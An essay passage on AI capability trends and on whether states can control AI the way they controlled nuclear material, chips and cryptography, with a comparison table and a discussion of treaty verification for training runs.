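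Some AI skills are improving more slowly than others. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

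OpenAI's own results are similar. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far less than 27 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

Naam is probably right about the level, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. In March its agents succeeded at 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded at 35 per cent of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. At METR's rate it would have nearly quadrupled, and the published figures don't show whether growth was that fast.

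The length of the tasks a model can complete is most informative about hacking, where an attacker benefits from a model that can work alone through many steps and retry after a failure. It is much less informative about targeting. The school in Minab was on the target list because of an old database record, and a model that could complete far longer tasks would have made no difference unless someone had asked it to check the record.

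### The technologies side by side

The entries in this table are necessarily simplified. "Public cryptography" means strong encryption that anyone can study and use.

| Technology | First owner | Who paid | Speed of spread | Ease of copying | State's main lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | US government | Taxpayers | Second state after four years, nine states after 80 | Very hard, because it needs plants and rare material | Ownership of the material, then inspections |
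| Microchips | Private companies | Companies, helped by military and space orders | Into civilian products within a decade | Hard for advanced chips | Early purchases, now export controls |
| Biotechnology | Universities and companies | Public grants and investors | Worldwide over decades | Organisms multiply, but skills take years to learn | Research funding and laboratory rules |
| Public cryptography | University researchers | Public grants, then companies | About 20 years from publication to web browsers | Easy | Standards, and export controls until 2000 |
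| AI models | Mostly companies | Mostly investors | Open-weight versions in about three to seven months | Easy for anyone who has the weights | Contracts, testing and limits on access |
| AI computing clusters | Governments and universities, then companies | Mostly companies | Three-quarters of performance still in the United States | Hard, because it needs chips, power and money | Export controls on chips |

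AI's abilities are easy to copy, but the equipment it depends on is not. This was partly true of computing too, since software spreads easily while few companies can make advanced processors. But a rival can't learn to make a processor by using one, whereas it can copy some of an AI model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

Governments funded a much smaller share of the development of AI than of nuclear weapons. They therefore have no automatic claim to the results, and they became customers after companies had set their own terms.

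### Do states always take control of strategic technology?

Public cryptography is the best counterexample to the claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that states always gain authority over the security uses of dual-use technologies. A state had the crucial idea first but could not keep control of it.

In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. But in 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the same basic idea, and other academics found a practical method the following year. Companies later built the technology into browsers, banking systems and telephones. Export controls and the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip designed to allow official access to communications, did not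 stop them for long.

The claim is false if "authority over security uses" means that a state can stop rivals and private citizens from using a technology, because states could not do this with cryptography. If it means only that governments decide which ciphers protect their own secrets, the claim is true but hardly worth making, since any large customer decides what it uses.

States did keep some secret influence. The CIA read other countries' messages through Crypto AG for decades, and in 2026 AI companies told the NSA about their encryption discoveries before telling the public. This influence can be very valuable, but a government loses much of it once someone finds the weakness or publishes a better method.

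The US government lost control of encryption because anyone could copy the mathematics, foreign programmers could write the software, and online businesses needed strong encryption to protect their customers. None of this applied to plutonium, which only a few large plants could make. With chips, the government lost its early influence when civilian demand grew, then regained some power over foreign buyers after production of the best chips became concentrated in a few companies. Governments want to control a technology because it is strategically important, but their success seems to depend more on whether there is something scarce they can find and withhold.

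On this view, governments will probably keep considerable power over closed frontier models and the clusters that run them. The Commerce Department's order in June took effect in 90 minutes because one company ran the service. The same order would have done little to restrict Kimi K3 once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

### What the nuclear analogy explains

People who want a national AI project often point to the Manhattan Project, and those who want international controls point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The nuclear analogy is most useful for thinking about scarce inputs. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier labs need huge numbers of advanced chips. Governments can count both and find many of the sites that use them.

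Negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how hard it is to agree on inspection. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and scientists could not calculate how much doubt a government should accept. This dispute and other disagreements prevented a complete ban, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

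Daley imagines a modern equivalent in which the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a certain size. Labs and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare these records with lists of chips. The two governments would therefore depend on private companies for much of the evidence.

A monitoring agreement between states could easily get stuck in a loop. Each side would share less for fear that its records might expose its military work or its labs' methods. The other side would then be less sure that nobody was cheating, and its politicians would demand more access. Better AI could make this worse, because states can use it to infer more secrets from the same records. Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a state has kept its promise, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government.

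AI models are much harder to track than nuclear material because they can be copied. Inspectors can account for plutonium by weighing what enters and leaves a plant, since each kilogram can be in only one place. This method doesn't work for model weights, which can be copied to thousands of places without removing the original. Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it ends may therefore be too late to do anything about the model.

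A limit on nuclear material also stays useful for longer than a limit on the computing power used to train AI. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but AI training methods improve so quickly that within two years a lab could match the results of a training run just above the limit while staying well below it. Some models also perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, which requires no new training run that inspectors could notice.

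Daley calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that it helps explain how to check an agreement but not why rivals would want one. Some nuclear treaties depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If a country thinks winning the AI race would give it a permanent advantage, it has little reason to slow down or give warning.

The short gap between American and Chinese models makes a permanent lead look less likely and an agreement to exchange warnings more attractive to both countries. But METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which might allow a short lead to grow. Which of these matters more is probably the most important open question about the analogy, and the labs hold most of the evidence.

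Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what others do with technologies like AI rather than who has them. Two rivals could agree, for example, not to use AI to attack hospitals. Investigators could examine an attack without entering any lab, but they might struggle to prove who was behind it, and they could act only after patients had been harmed.
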